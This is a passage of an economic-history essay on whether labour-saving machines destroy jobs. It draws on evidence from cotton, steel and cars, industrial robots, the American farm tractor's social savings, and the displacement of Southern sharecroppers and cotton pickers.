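Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used this rule to explain why employment in American manufacturing grew and later shrank as productivity rose. Output per worker in cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, yet mill employment grew sharply because Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth. In the later twentieth century, productivity kept rising but employment fell. Mills weaving cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

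Bessen's explanation is that people first buy a product for its most valuable uses. When cloth is expensive, each member of a family may own one set of clothes, and a lower price brings in many buyers who could not afford even one. Later the family buys spare clothes, then curtains. Once it has all the cloth it wants, further price cuts barely increase sales. Bessen estimated elasticities for three industries near the start and end of this process. The job effects in the table follow from his rule.

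| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs of 1% more output per worker | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs of 1% more output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +1.13% | 0.02 (1995) | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.49% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.77% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.85% |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His demand curves fit the data closely, but many smooth curves would fit a long, smooth trend, so the fit alone is weak evidence. The timing is better evidence, because consumption took off after inventions made each product cheaper: the power loom's arrival in American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Rising incomes seem a weaker explanation for cotton, since income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour rose more than eight hundredfold. Imports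 account for some of the job losses in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

Demand for food levelled off early. Ricardo quoted Adam Smith on "the narrow capacity of the human stomach", and contrasted it with the desire for houses, clothes and furniture, which seemed to have no limit. Bessen cites estimates that the labour productivity of American corn, oats and wheat growers rose by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth, not far below the 3 per cent in cotton and steel. Yet factories hired rapidly while farming's share of employment fell. Exports can help one country's farmers for a while, but a machine that makes food cheaper will usually shrink the farm workforce.

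The farm workers' best hope is then a job in another industry. The clerk who saves $2 a week on food spends the money on something else, which somebody has to make. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, therefore expects automation to disrupt workers' lives by moving them between industries, but thinks it might not cause mass unemployment. His rule also applies only if people still do some part of the work. If machines do all of it, the industry can sell any amount without hiring anyone.

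### More jobs, and new kinds of jobs

Two centuries of labour-saving machines have not caused permanent mass unemployment. American employment more than tripled between 1910 and 2000, mostly because the population grew from 92 million to 281 million. Still, the number of jobs per hundred residents also rose, from about 42 to 46, even as machines took over most farm work and a good deal of factory work. This is strong evidence against the idea that the amount of work is fixed, but these figures don't measure how displaced workers fared or whether the new jobs were better.

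Very few occupations vanished. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, like boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made it obsolete, like telegraph operators. He found only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. In most other jobs, machines took over only some of the tasks. But an occupation can remain on the census list with a small fraction of its former workers, as farming did.

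Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured the arrival of new work. To identify new job titles, they compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of titles between 1940 and 2018. They linked the titles to census records on workers and to patents. They sorted the patents by whether an invention was likely to automate an occupation's tasks or to add to what its workers could produce.

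Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. Optimists like to cite this figure and often overstate it. For example, a chart by the investment firm Apollo, *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940* (2024), presents job specialties as whole occupations. Wind turbine technician is a new title within the old trade of maintaining machinery. Sommelier is also a new title, but it owes more to rising incomes than to any machine.

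The study used patents to distinguish two kinds of invention. Those that added to what workers could produce tended to bring new job titles and raise demand for the occupation, while those that automated its tasks lowered demand. Since about 1980, the negative effect of automation on demand has grown stronger, but the positive effect of the other inventions has not. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced machinist might reasonably have moved into one of the earlier new jobs, but would have found it harder to become a software engineer. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern in industry data. Over the three decades before 2019, automation displaced workers faster and the creation of new tasks for them weakened, especially in manufacturing.

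Machines have not always favoured educated workers, either. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) studied American manufacturing between 1860 and 1930, measuring skill by literacy. To separate cause from effect, they used immigration. Newcomers settled near earlier arrivals from the same country, so immigration changed the mix of literate and illiterate workers more in some counties than in others. Between 1860 and 1880, machinery made both groups more productive, especially the less skilled. After about 1890, it replaced less-skilled workers.

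That change limited how far immigration pushed down the relative wages of illiterate workers. Immigration after 1897 raised their relative supply by 35 per cent. Lafortune and colleagues calculate that their relative wages had to fall by at most 7 per cent for manufacturers to absorb them, because factories could hire the cheaper workers and put off buying machines. With the older methods, which used machines and unskilled workers together, the fall could have been as much as 35 per cent. Ricardo had made a related point when he wrote that "machinery and labour are in constant competition".

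### Industrial robots since 1990

Industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble in factories, allow a more direct test of the optimistic premise because they are counted by industry and country and do work that people recently did. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents live and work, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. They counted a zone as more exposed to robots if its workers had been concentrated in industries that later bought many of them, such as car making.

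American firms might have bought robots because they were short of workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe as an instrumental variable. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work in a commuting zone by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by about 0.77 per cent, compared with less exposed zones. After allowing for the rest of the country's gains from cheaper goods, they estimated that the national share of people in work fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. Losses were largest among manual factory workers.

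These results are evidence against the premise that displaced workers readily find other work, at least within a decade or two. They depend heavily on car-making areas, which had other troubles in those years, though Acemoglu and Restrepo still found the losses after accounting for Chinese imports. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they also depend on a model of how benefits spread between regions.

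Studies of Europe are more encouraging. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 rich countries, most of them European, between 1993 and 2007. It estimated that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It found no significant fall in total hours worked, although less-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

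Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), applied an approach similar to the American one to local areas in Germany. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too, but growth in services made up for the loss. Existing workers mostly stayed with the same employer, often in new tasks. The harm fell mainly on people entering the workforce, some of whom went to university instead. Since similar methods found different effects in the two countries, it is hard to attribute those effects to robots alone. German employers' readiness to retrain workers may partly explain the difference.

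Comparisons between firms make robots look even better for employment, but they can mislead. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and increased employment by about 10 per cent, while firms without robots lost jobs. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, found the same pattern in France, but rivals lost more jobs than adopters gained, so employment in the industry fell. If one factory buys robots and hires ten people while its competitors dismiss fifteen, a study of that factory alone will show a gain of ten jobs even though the industry has lost five.

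Newer estimates cover software and other equipment as well as robots. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and compared how each group's pay and hours changed between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and hours per person fell by 8.2 per cent. A group that gained 10 per cent more new tasks had 8.5 per cent higher relative wages and worked 26 per cent more hours. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in wages between groups.

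Workers who lost tasks to machines, and whose wages fell 12 per cent relative to other workers', could still end up able to buy either more or less than before. If other workers' real wages rose by 20 per cent, theirs rose by about 6 per cent, but if other workers' rose by only 5 per cent, theirs fell by about 8 per cent. Over these decades the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell, so for many of them the general gain was probably too small to make up for the tasks they had lost.

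## What the tractor was worth to the American economy

Workers who lose tasks to a machine can still end up better off if the machine makes the whole country rich enough. Economic historians' estimates of the labour saved by the farm tractor range from 850,000 workers to 8.4 million. The larger figure implies a gain worth 8 per cent of American output in 1954.

### How tractors replaced horses

In 1900, American farmers worked with their own muscle, animals and steam engines. According to White, steam traction engines weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into soft ground and were liable to explode. The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and were nearly as heavy. They could plough and thresh, but only on hard, dry ground.

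In 1917 Henry Ford brought out the Fordson, the first small tractor to succeed. By then typical tractor weights had fallen to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds, and prices to under $1,000. In 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395. The Fordson ploughed well, but it was too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for that job and feed them all year.

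International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, which it sold widely from 1925. The Farmall was light and stood high off the ground, so it could weed a growing crop as well as plough. Two years later Deere added a power lift, which saved the farmer from raising the implement by hand at every turn. Rubber tyres followed in 1932. They did less damage to fields and let tractors go faster. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that 95 per cent of new tractors had them within six years.

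Olmstead and Rhode measured the tractor's spread by the share of farms that had one and by tractors' share of all the pulling power on farms.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (power) | 72.3% | 97% |

The figures for power are higher than those for ownership because larger farms bought tractors first. Many small farms never bought one, and in 1954 about a quarter of all farms had neither a tractor nor a working animal. Some of their owners probably paid a neighbour or a contractor to do the work. The South adopted tractors later. In 1959 tractors were on 89 per cent of farms in the states around the Great Lakes but on only 47 per cent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

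Farmers kept horses for years after buying a tractor. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had working animals. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Some writers on AI treat this decline as a warning for human workers.

### America in 1954 without tractors

Economists measure what a technology is worth to a country by its *social savings*, the extra resources the country would need to produce the same output with the next best technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel made the method famous by applying it to American railways. Without railways, people in 1890 could have shipped most goods by river and canal, and he estimated that this would have cost the country only about 1 per cent of national income.

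Steckel and White imagine a 1954 in which farmers have gone back to horses and mules. The country is poorer in this scenario, mainly because farming with animals requires more land and labour.

Farmers in 1910 kept 6.82 working animals for every 100 acres of crops. At 1954 yields, a year's feed for one animal took up 1.7 acres of hay, 1.25 of corn and 0.3 of oats, besides pasture:

6.82 × (1.7 + 1.25 + 0.3) ≈ 22 acres

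Crops would fail on another 4 acres, so about 26 of every 100 acres would produce nothing for people to use. Crops fail on farms with tractors too, so only the other 22 acres would be lost because of horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate the same proportion from historical records, with farm animals eating the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920.

Farmers harvested 329 million acres in 1954. Growing feed for the horses would have raised this to 429 million, but Steckel and White thought that just under 400 million acres were available. They therefore assumed that the country would stop exporting grain and adding to its stores of unsold crops, and that people would eat slightly less because they would be poorer. This brought the requirement down to 382 million acres, including about 53 million that farmers actually used as pasture.

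They next worked out how many people it would take to farm this land. In 1910, 12.1 million workers had farmed 310 million acres, or about 39 workers for every 1,000 acres. Using each state's own ratio, Steckel and White calculated that farms in 1954 would have needed 14.4 million workers, when they actually used the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time ones. The other 8.42 million would have had to come from the rest of the economy. Steckel and White valued their time at $1.65 an hour, the average wage of ordinary workers in goods-producing industries such as manufacturing:

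8.42 million workers × 2,000 hours × $1.65 = $27.8 billion

The remaining items are small by comparison.

| Item | Value in 1954 |
|---|---|
| Labour released from farms | $27.8 billion |
| Exports that farmers could keep selling | $1.0 billion |
| Additions to crop stores | $0.6 billion |
| Pasture that farmers did not have to plough up | $0.2 billion |
| Less fuel for tractors | −$0.4 billion |
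| Total | $29.2 billion |

The table has no entry for the price of the tractors because Steckel and White assumed that, without tractors, farmers would have spent the same money on horses. They based this on the fact that farmers had about as much invested in animals and machinery per acre in 1954 as in 1910, after adjusting for inflation.

The total was 8.0 per cent of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced. That was about $177 per American, or more than two and a half weeks' pay at $1.65 an hour. Output per person doubled between 1910 and 1954. On this estimate, it would have risen by 84 per cent without the machines, so they account for about a sixth of the growth.

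Steckel and White attribute the contrast with railways to the quality of the alternatives. A canal boat could do most of a railway's work at not much higher cost, but a horse needed far more human labour than a tractor and ate part of the crop.

The 8.42 million figure overstates how many people machines pushed off farms. It includes about 2.3 million jobs that never existed, which horse-powered farms would have had to add to the 12.1 million of 1910 to feed a larger population and more animals. It also includes people who left farming for better work.

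### Why Olmstead and Rhode's figure is so much smaller

Olmstead and Rhode started from US Department of Agriculture studies of how long farm tasks took. Tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of looking after animals in 1944, compared with the methods of 1917 to 1921. The total of 1.7 billion hours equals the work of about 850,000 people at 2,000 hours a year, or about 8 per cent of all the labour farms needed. This share of farm labour matches Steckel and White's 8 per cent of national output only by coincidence.

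| | Olmstead and Rhode | Steckel and White |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1944 | 1954 |
| Machines covered | Tractors | Tractors, combine harvesters and mechanical pickers |
| Compared with | The same land farmed by the methods of 1917–21 | 1910 methods on more land, to feed more people and horses |
| Hours saved a year | 1.7 billion | 16.8 billion |
| Equivalent in workers | 850,000 | 8.4 million |

The ten years between the two estimates explain some of the gap, because the number of tractors was still rising fast. Olmstead and Rhode made a rougher estimate for the later period. They calculated that farming the 1959 crops with as much labour per acre as in 1944 would have taken 3.67 billion more hours than farmers actually worked. They cautiously credited the tractor with three-quarters of the time saved before harvest and none of the time saved during it. They then added the hours farmers no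 longer spent on animals and subtracted the time spent repairing tractors.

This brought the total labor saved by 1960 to at least 3.44 billion hours a year, or the work of 1.72 million workers, which accounts for 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Crediting the tractor with all the time saved before harvest and a quarter of the time saved during it would raise the total to about 2.2 million workers.

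Most of the remaining gap comes from what each pair attributed to the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode added up the hours saved on tasks that tractors took over. Steckel and White took the entire farm workforce of 1910 and scaled it up with the acreage. Besides growing crops, those 12.1 million people milked cows, fed pigs and drove wagons to town, so their method counts any labour that farmers later saved on those jobs by other means as saved by farm machinery. Cars and trucks alone saved farmers 1.5 billion hours a year by 1944. Olmstead and Rhode left those hours out of their tractor total of 1.7 billion, along with 1.1 billion hours that farmers no longer spent growing feed.

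Steckel and White have good reason to include combines and pickers, which depended on the same engines. Counting the milking machine is harder to justify. Their 8 per cent is better read as an estimate for farm mechanisation as a whole.

Pricing Olmstead and Rhode's 3.44 billion hours at $1.65 each gives a rough lower figure for the tractor alone of $5.7 billion, or 1.6 per cent of GNP in 1954. Including the hours saved on growing feed brings this to about 2 per cent, twice Fogel's estimate for the railways. The calculation mixes figures from different years. It also leaves out the value of the land that horses no longer needed, so the true figure is probably higher.

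### How far to trust the 8 per cent

Labour makes up 95 per cent of Steckel and White's total, so their estimate depends heavily on the $1.65 wage. That wage is right for a man who left a farm for an average factory job. It is too high for one who ended up sweeping floors in a small town, and the country gained nothing when a man released from farm work found no other job. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that the released workers found good jobs, and what became of them has to be established separately.

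The economy had room to gain from workers leaving farms. Pardey and Alston's *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* reports that farming employed 37.9 per cent of the labour force in 1900 but produced only 15.5 per cent of national output. Output per worker was therefore about three times as high in the rest of the economy. But the people who moved often had less schooling and none of the skills that factories paid for, so not all of them could expect to earn the average wage there.

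The result also depends on the hours worked. In valuing labor, Steckel and White assumed 2,000 hours a year per worker, but farm workers in 1910 averaged about 1,860. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions. The first three rows are Steckel and White's own results, and the others are recalculated from their figures.

| Assumption | Social savings | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
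| Main estimate | $29.2 billion | 8.0% |
| Farmers grow crops in the proportions of 1909 | $31.2 billion | 8.6% |
| Machines also raised corn yields | About $31 billion | 8.5% |
| Farm workers with horses average 1,860 hours | $25.8 billion | 7.1% |
| Released workers produce three-quarters as much as the wage implies | $22.2 billion | 6.1% |
| Released workers produce half as much as the wage implies | $15.3 billion | 4.2% |

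Some other doubts matter less. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent $1.5 billion on tractor fuel, oil and repairs in 1955, far more than the $0.4 billion that Steckel and White deducted for fuel. Deducting the higher amount would lower the result only to 7.7 per cent.

Measures of farm productivity suggest a bigger correction. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Innovation, Growth, and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, calculate that farm output per hour of labour grew by 2.16 per cent a year between 1910 and 1950. Output per unit of all inputs, including land, machines and materials, grew by only 0.83 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over the forty years. Farmers using the old methods would therefore have needed about 39 per cent more inputs for the same output. Those extra inputs would have cost $29.2 billion only if farms were already using about $75 billion of inputs,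 in a period when all their field crops were worth about $17 billion a year.

Farmers also sold meat and milk, but not nearly enough to close that gap. It more likely arises because productivity indexes value farm labour at what it earned on farms, which was much less than a factory wage. The 39 per cent also includes the benefits of better seed and fertiliser, so this comparison suggests that the 8 per cent is too high unless most released workers went on to earn factory wages.

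People's eating habits would probably also have changed. Steckel and White assumed that people would have eaten a little less because they were poorer, but didn't account for the effect of higher food prices. Farmers fed about four-fifths of their corn to animals. If meat had become much more expensive, people would have eaten more bread and less beef, and the country would have needed fewer acres and farm workers than Steckel and White assumed.

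Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Steckel and White assumed that the value of each worker would stay the same as industry lost 8.4 million of them, perhaps a sixth of the people who worked outside farming in 1954. But as workers became scarcer, factories would have had to give up increasingly valuable production.

They also kept crop yields at their 1954 level, though faster machines had helped to raise them. A farmer with a tractor could wait to plant until the risk of frost had passed, and harvest quickly once the crop was ripe. An earlier study had credited mechanisation with a third of the century's increase in corn yields, and allowing for that gives the 8.5 per cent in the table.

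The total does not include the value of easier work. When a horse-drawn plough reached the end of a row or got stuck, one or two people had to lift it out of the soil, turn the horses and set it back in place. Tractors with hydraulic lifts made this lifting unnecessary.

The calculation also leaves out what people lost during the change. Social savings compare two settled economies in the same year, as if the 8.4 million had always worked in industry. Nothing is subtracted for months without pay, the cost of moving, or skills that had become worthless. It also omits the losses of shopkeepers in small market towns, many of which, White writes, almost ceased to exist as their customers left. These losses came mostly in the decades before 1954, while the savings continued every year. A full account would add up both over time, which nobody has done for the tractor.

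By the mid-1950s, mechanisation was probably saving the country several per cent of its output each year. Eight per cent looks like a high estimate of the monetary gain, and the tractor accounted for only part of it.

### Who received the gain

Tractor manufacturers kept little of the economic value that tractors created. Hundreds of firms entered the business in the first two decades of the twentieth century, and competition forced down prices. When Ford cut the price of the Fordson in 1922, International Harvester had to match it. Many other manufacturers merged or closed.

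In 1955 farmers spent about $0.7 billion on new tractors, after subtracting what they got for old ones. That was 2.4 per cent of the annual saving Steckel and White estimated, or 12 per cent of the lower figure of $5.7 billion, and the makers still had to pay for steel and wages out of it. Similarly, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices.

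Farmers bought the tractors, but competition among them passed much of the gain on to people who bought food. People buy only a little more food when its price falls. Suppose farmers bring 5 per cent more wheat to market and can sell it all only if the price drops by 20 per cent. For every $100 they used to receive, they now receive $84. Consumers get more wheat for less money, and farmers have to cut their costs to keep the income they had.

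Land no longer needed to feed horses made this worse. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the cropland used to feed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had used also went to other purposes, chiefly cattle. They think the extra land "almost surely depressed" crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s and to pressure for government support.

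The share of disposable income that American families spent on food fell from 23.4 per cent in 1929 to 9.9 per cent in 2005 (Clauson 2006, *In The Long Run*). It was 16.8 per cent in 1960 (USDA Economic Research Service, *Average share of income spent on total food in the United States*), so roughly half of the fall came during the decades when tractors spread.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. households' share of disposable personal income spent on food has declined* attributes the fall in that share since the mid-1940s to rising incomes as well as to lower inflation-adjusted food prices. Steckel and White assume that a 10 per cent rise in income increases food consumption by about 2 per cent. On that assumption, a family whose income doubled while food prices stayed the same would see food drop from 23.4 to about 13 per cent of its budget, even without the tractor.

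Cheaper farm products can help household budgets less now than they once did. Alston and Pardey note that American farmers received only 14.6 cents of each dollar consumers spent on food in 2017. Processors, shops and restaurants took most of the rest. Food takes about 10 per cent of income, so a typical household pays farmers roughly 1.5 per cent of what it earns. *Share of disposable personal income spent on food continues to decline* (Zeballos and Sinclair, 2025) reports that Americans spent more on eating out than on groceries in 2024.

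Landowners did well or badly depending on where their land was. The tractor in effect gave the country more farmland, which tends to hold down rents, and Steckel and White value the use of an extra acre of pasture in 1954 at only about $3 a year. But farmers with tractors could work more ground and competed for it. Between 1909 and 1954 farmers abandoned about 15 million acres of cropland in the East and Southeast, partly because prices were low and partly because cities were spreading, and added 19 million acres in the states from the Dakotas to Missouri. Cotton moved from the humid Deep South to west Texas, where mechanical pickers worked better. Machines could thus benefit owners of flat, dry land while making hillside farms in the East not worth planting.

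Farmers who bought a tractor early and expanded were the most likely to gain. They had lower costs but could still sell at the old price until enough of their neighbours bought tractors too. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, an average of 120 acres each. Other families had probably been farming much of that land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, and that the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297.

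The families who still farm are now better off than most. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* gives the median income of farm households in 2022 as $95,418, compared with $74,580 for all American households. Part of the farm households' income comes from jobs off the farm. Hired crop workers, many of them seasonal migrants, are still typically poor. The comparison also leaves out the families who sold up or lost their tenancies, and it doesn't show how many of them had wanted to go.

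## Pushed or pulled: why people left American farms

Steckel and White valued every worker released from farming at the same wage, whether a machine had displaced him or he had left for a better job. But a worker who chose to leave preferred his new job to farming, while a displaced worker may have taken a job he would have refused a year earlier.

People may have left American farms because demand for workers rose elsewhere (*pull*) or because it fell on the farms (*push*). If they were pulled, tractors mostly filled gaps that people had already left, and displacement did little harm. Olmstead and Rhode note that farmers liked the tractor partly because it let them finish work on time without relying on hired help, which was often hard to find. If people were pushed, many lost their livelihoods, and that harm has to be weighed against the tractor's benefits.

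### What wages can reveal

Suppose the farmers of an invented county hire 800 hands at $4 a day. Each extra dollar on the daily wage makes farmers want 200 fewer hands and brings 200 more people forward to do the work:

Hands wanted = 1,600 − 200 × wage

People willing = 200 × wage

Then the farmers buy tractors and want 400 fewer hands at any given wage. Pay falls to $3, where farmers want 600 hands and 600 people are willing to work. Suppose instead that nobody buys a tractor but a factory opens nearby, and 400 fewer people are willing to do farm work at any given wage. Farmers have to compete with the factory for workers, and pay rises to $5.

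| | Daily wage | Hands employed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $4 | 800 |
| Tractors only (push) | $3 | 600 |
| Factory only (pull) | $5 | 600 |
| Tractors and factory | $4 | 400 |

The tractors and the factory each reduce the number of farm workers by 200, so we need to look at wages to tell the two cases apart. With the tractors, the daily wage falls from $4 to $3 for the 600 who stay. The 200 who leave have found something they prefer to farm work at $3, though they would have given it up to farm at $4. With the factory, the wage rises from $4 to $5 for those who stay, and those who leave have turned down farm work at $5.

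When machines push workers off farms while better jobs elsewhere pull them away, the farm wage may not change, even if half the workers leave. A change in the wage therefore shows only which force was stronger. Wages are also a poor guide where workers receive housing or a share of the crop as well as cash, as they did in much of the South.

### The national evidence

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, tried to separate push from pull in 12 industrialised countries since the nineteenth century. They found that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960, and that pull mattered more in countries at an early stage of the shift out of farming.

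Researchers have used relative prices to tell whether workers were pushed or pulled off farms. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, which economists call Engel's law. When farming improves, the country needs fewer farmers to feed itself, and farm goods become cheaper relative to manufactured goods. When industry improves, factories can pay more and attract workers from farms, and manufactured goods become cheaper relative to food. Workers leave farming in both cases, but the relative price moves in opposite directions.

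An earlier version of the paper, *Structural Change out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke 2009), covered 13 countries and concluded that pull had been somewhat stronger on average. It dated the American shift from pull to push more precisely, finding that pull was clearly stronger before the First World War and that push became stronger after the Second.

The price test is better at detecting pull than push. In the model, equal progress on farms and in factories makes manufactured goods more expensive, because as people get richer they want a lot more manufactured goods and only a little more food. So a fall in the price of manufactured goods is good evidence of pull, but a modest rise doesn't show whether push or pull was stronger. The basic model also leaves out foreign trade. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke acknowledge that in a small country open to trade, better farming methods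 would draw workers into agriculture, because farmers could sell the extra food abroad. The United States was large, but it exported a lot of grain and cotton.

Two further problems matter more for the tractor. The two published findings leave a gap between 1920 and 1960, when American farmers bought most of their first tractors. Also, "push" has a milder meaning in this model than in the invented county. Workers in the model change sectors freely and at no cost, and better farm technology raises pay in both the countryside and the city. So a finding that push dominated after 1960 identifies where the technical progress came from, but it doesn't establish that the people who left were worse off.

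### Sharecroppers and the New Deal

The case that people were pushed off farms is strongest in the cotton South. Sharecroppers grew much of the cotton there, with each family working a landlord's plot for a year in return for part of the harvest, commonly half. The landlord also supplied the house, the mule and the tools, so a family that lost its plot lost its home too.

Black croppers also had less freedom to leave than the hypothetical farmhands. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes laws that barred planters from hiring each other's workers and made it a crime to be unemployed and without housing. Alongside these laws, planters used threats of violence and offers of protection from violence by others. Historians disagree about how well these methods worked, but where they did, we can't conclude that a family liked the terms because it stayed.

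Tractors were slow to reach this region. Replacing mules with a tractor cut the labour of planting and cultivating cotton by about 30 per cent, but planters still needed many pickers in the autumn. One way to secure them was to keep families on the land all year, and as long as a planter had to do that, a tractor saved him little.

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, part of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, changed this calculation by paying farmers to grow less cotton in order to raise its price. Suppose a planter receives $1,000 for leaving some of his land idle, and the croppers on it are entitled to half. If he replaces them with day labourers, who have no claim on the payment, he keeps the whole $1,000. He also needs fewer people, since he is growing less cotton.

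Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that this is roughly what happened. Informed observers in the 1920s had expected landlords to keep their tenants until a machine could pick cotton. Instead, landlords began in the 1930s to replace tenants and mules with wage workers and large machinery for the work before the harvest. Whatley blames the payments, which made rights to land more valuable without guaranteeing tenants a share, and the Depression, which made pickers easy to find. Once planters could hire pickers by the day at harvest, they no longer had to house them year-round, and a tractor became worth buying.

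The government's contracts prohibited landlords from displacing tenants in this way. Depew, Fishback and Rhode, in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013), found that the programme still played a significant part in displacing both Black and white sharecroppers. Holley points out in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* that tenants had no place on the county committees that ran the scheme, which is partly why the rule was weak. Many landowners kept their tenants' share of the money and evicted thousands of people, at a time when cities had so little work that some of the unemployed were going back to the land.

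Other families stayed but lost status. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) records that many sharecroppers became wage laborers, though it says the ban on displacement may have slowed this change.

All of this pushed people off farms, but tractors caused only part of it. A sharecropper evicted in 1935 might well have seen a tractor on his old plot the next spring, but the federal payment had given his landlord a reason to evict him and perhaps the money to buy the tractor. A law that paid tenants directly would have removed much of that reason.

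### The mechanical cotton picker

International Harvester announced a working cotton picker in 1942 and began selling it in 1948. These dates are consistent with either explanation, that machines pushed workers off farms or that other work pulled them away. *Second Emancipation*, a review of Holley's history of the machine, suggests that people leaving for war work may have made the picker seem more valuable to farmers.

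People who were there disagreed too. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Planters in the Delta, the flat cotton country in north-west Mississippi, told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. In South Carolina in 1950, 75 to 100 growers bought machines in case they ran short of workers, but still had people pick the crop by hand.

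*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) was the first attempt to settle the question statistically for the whole cotton belt, and its results supported the planters' account. Using a model of the supply of and demand for pickers, Peterson and Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. They thought the answer mattered morally because, if machines had pushed people out, the researchers and companies that developed the machines would share responsibility for the social harm.

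Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, objected that wages did not fit the view that pickers had mostly left for better jobs. If they had, farmers would have had to pay the remaining pickers more, but the real rate for picking a hundred pounds of cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. The amount of cotton picked by hand also fell, by more than 9 per cent a year. When both the price and the quantity of a kind of work fall, demand for it must have dropped.

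The falling rate shows that farmers wanted fewer pickers, but not how much poorer the remaining pickers became. Pickers were paid by weight, and cotton yields rose by 81 per cent over the same years. Someone who could gather 45 per cent more cotton a day from the heavier plants would have earned as much as before.

Grove and Heinicke also had better data on costs. They studied 12 states from California to the Carolinas and counted expenses that earlier work had left out, such as transporting and housing the pickers. The table gives the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton fibre, in cents at 1960 prices.

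| Region | By machine, 1949 | By hand, 1949 | By machine, 1964 | By hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta and nearby states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Western cotton growers, who had the most to save, switched to machine picking almost at once. In the Southeast, machine and hand picking cost about the same through the 1950s, and farmers went on picking nearly everything by hand. They mechanised fast from 1961, when the machine became consistently cheaper. This pattern is hard to explain by factory wages alone. But cost doesn't explain everything either, because machines were already cheaper in the Delta in 1949, yet planters there took the whole period to change over. Until chemical weedkillers improved in the late 1950s, they still needed workers to hoe weeds in early summer. A large plantation at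 Clarksdale, Mississippi, picked its whole crop by machine from 1944, while a 50,000-acre plantation in Arkansas waited until the late 1950s.

Grove and Heinicke then estimated how much of the yearly fall in hand picking each cause explained. The answer depended heavily on the assumptions.

| How they made the estimate | Cheaper machines | Higher wages outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger yields affect farmers and pickers | 47% | 4% |
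| Bigger yields affect pickers only, as Peterson and Kislev assumed | 10% | 26% |
| Direct estimate, without separate supply and demand | 56% | −7% |
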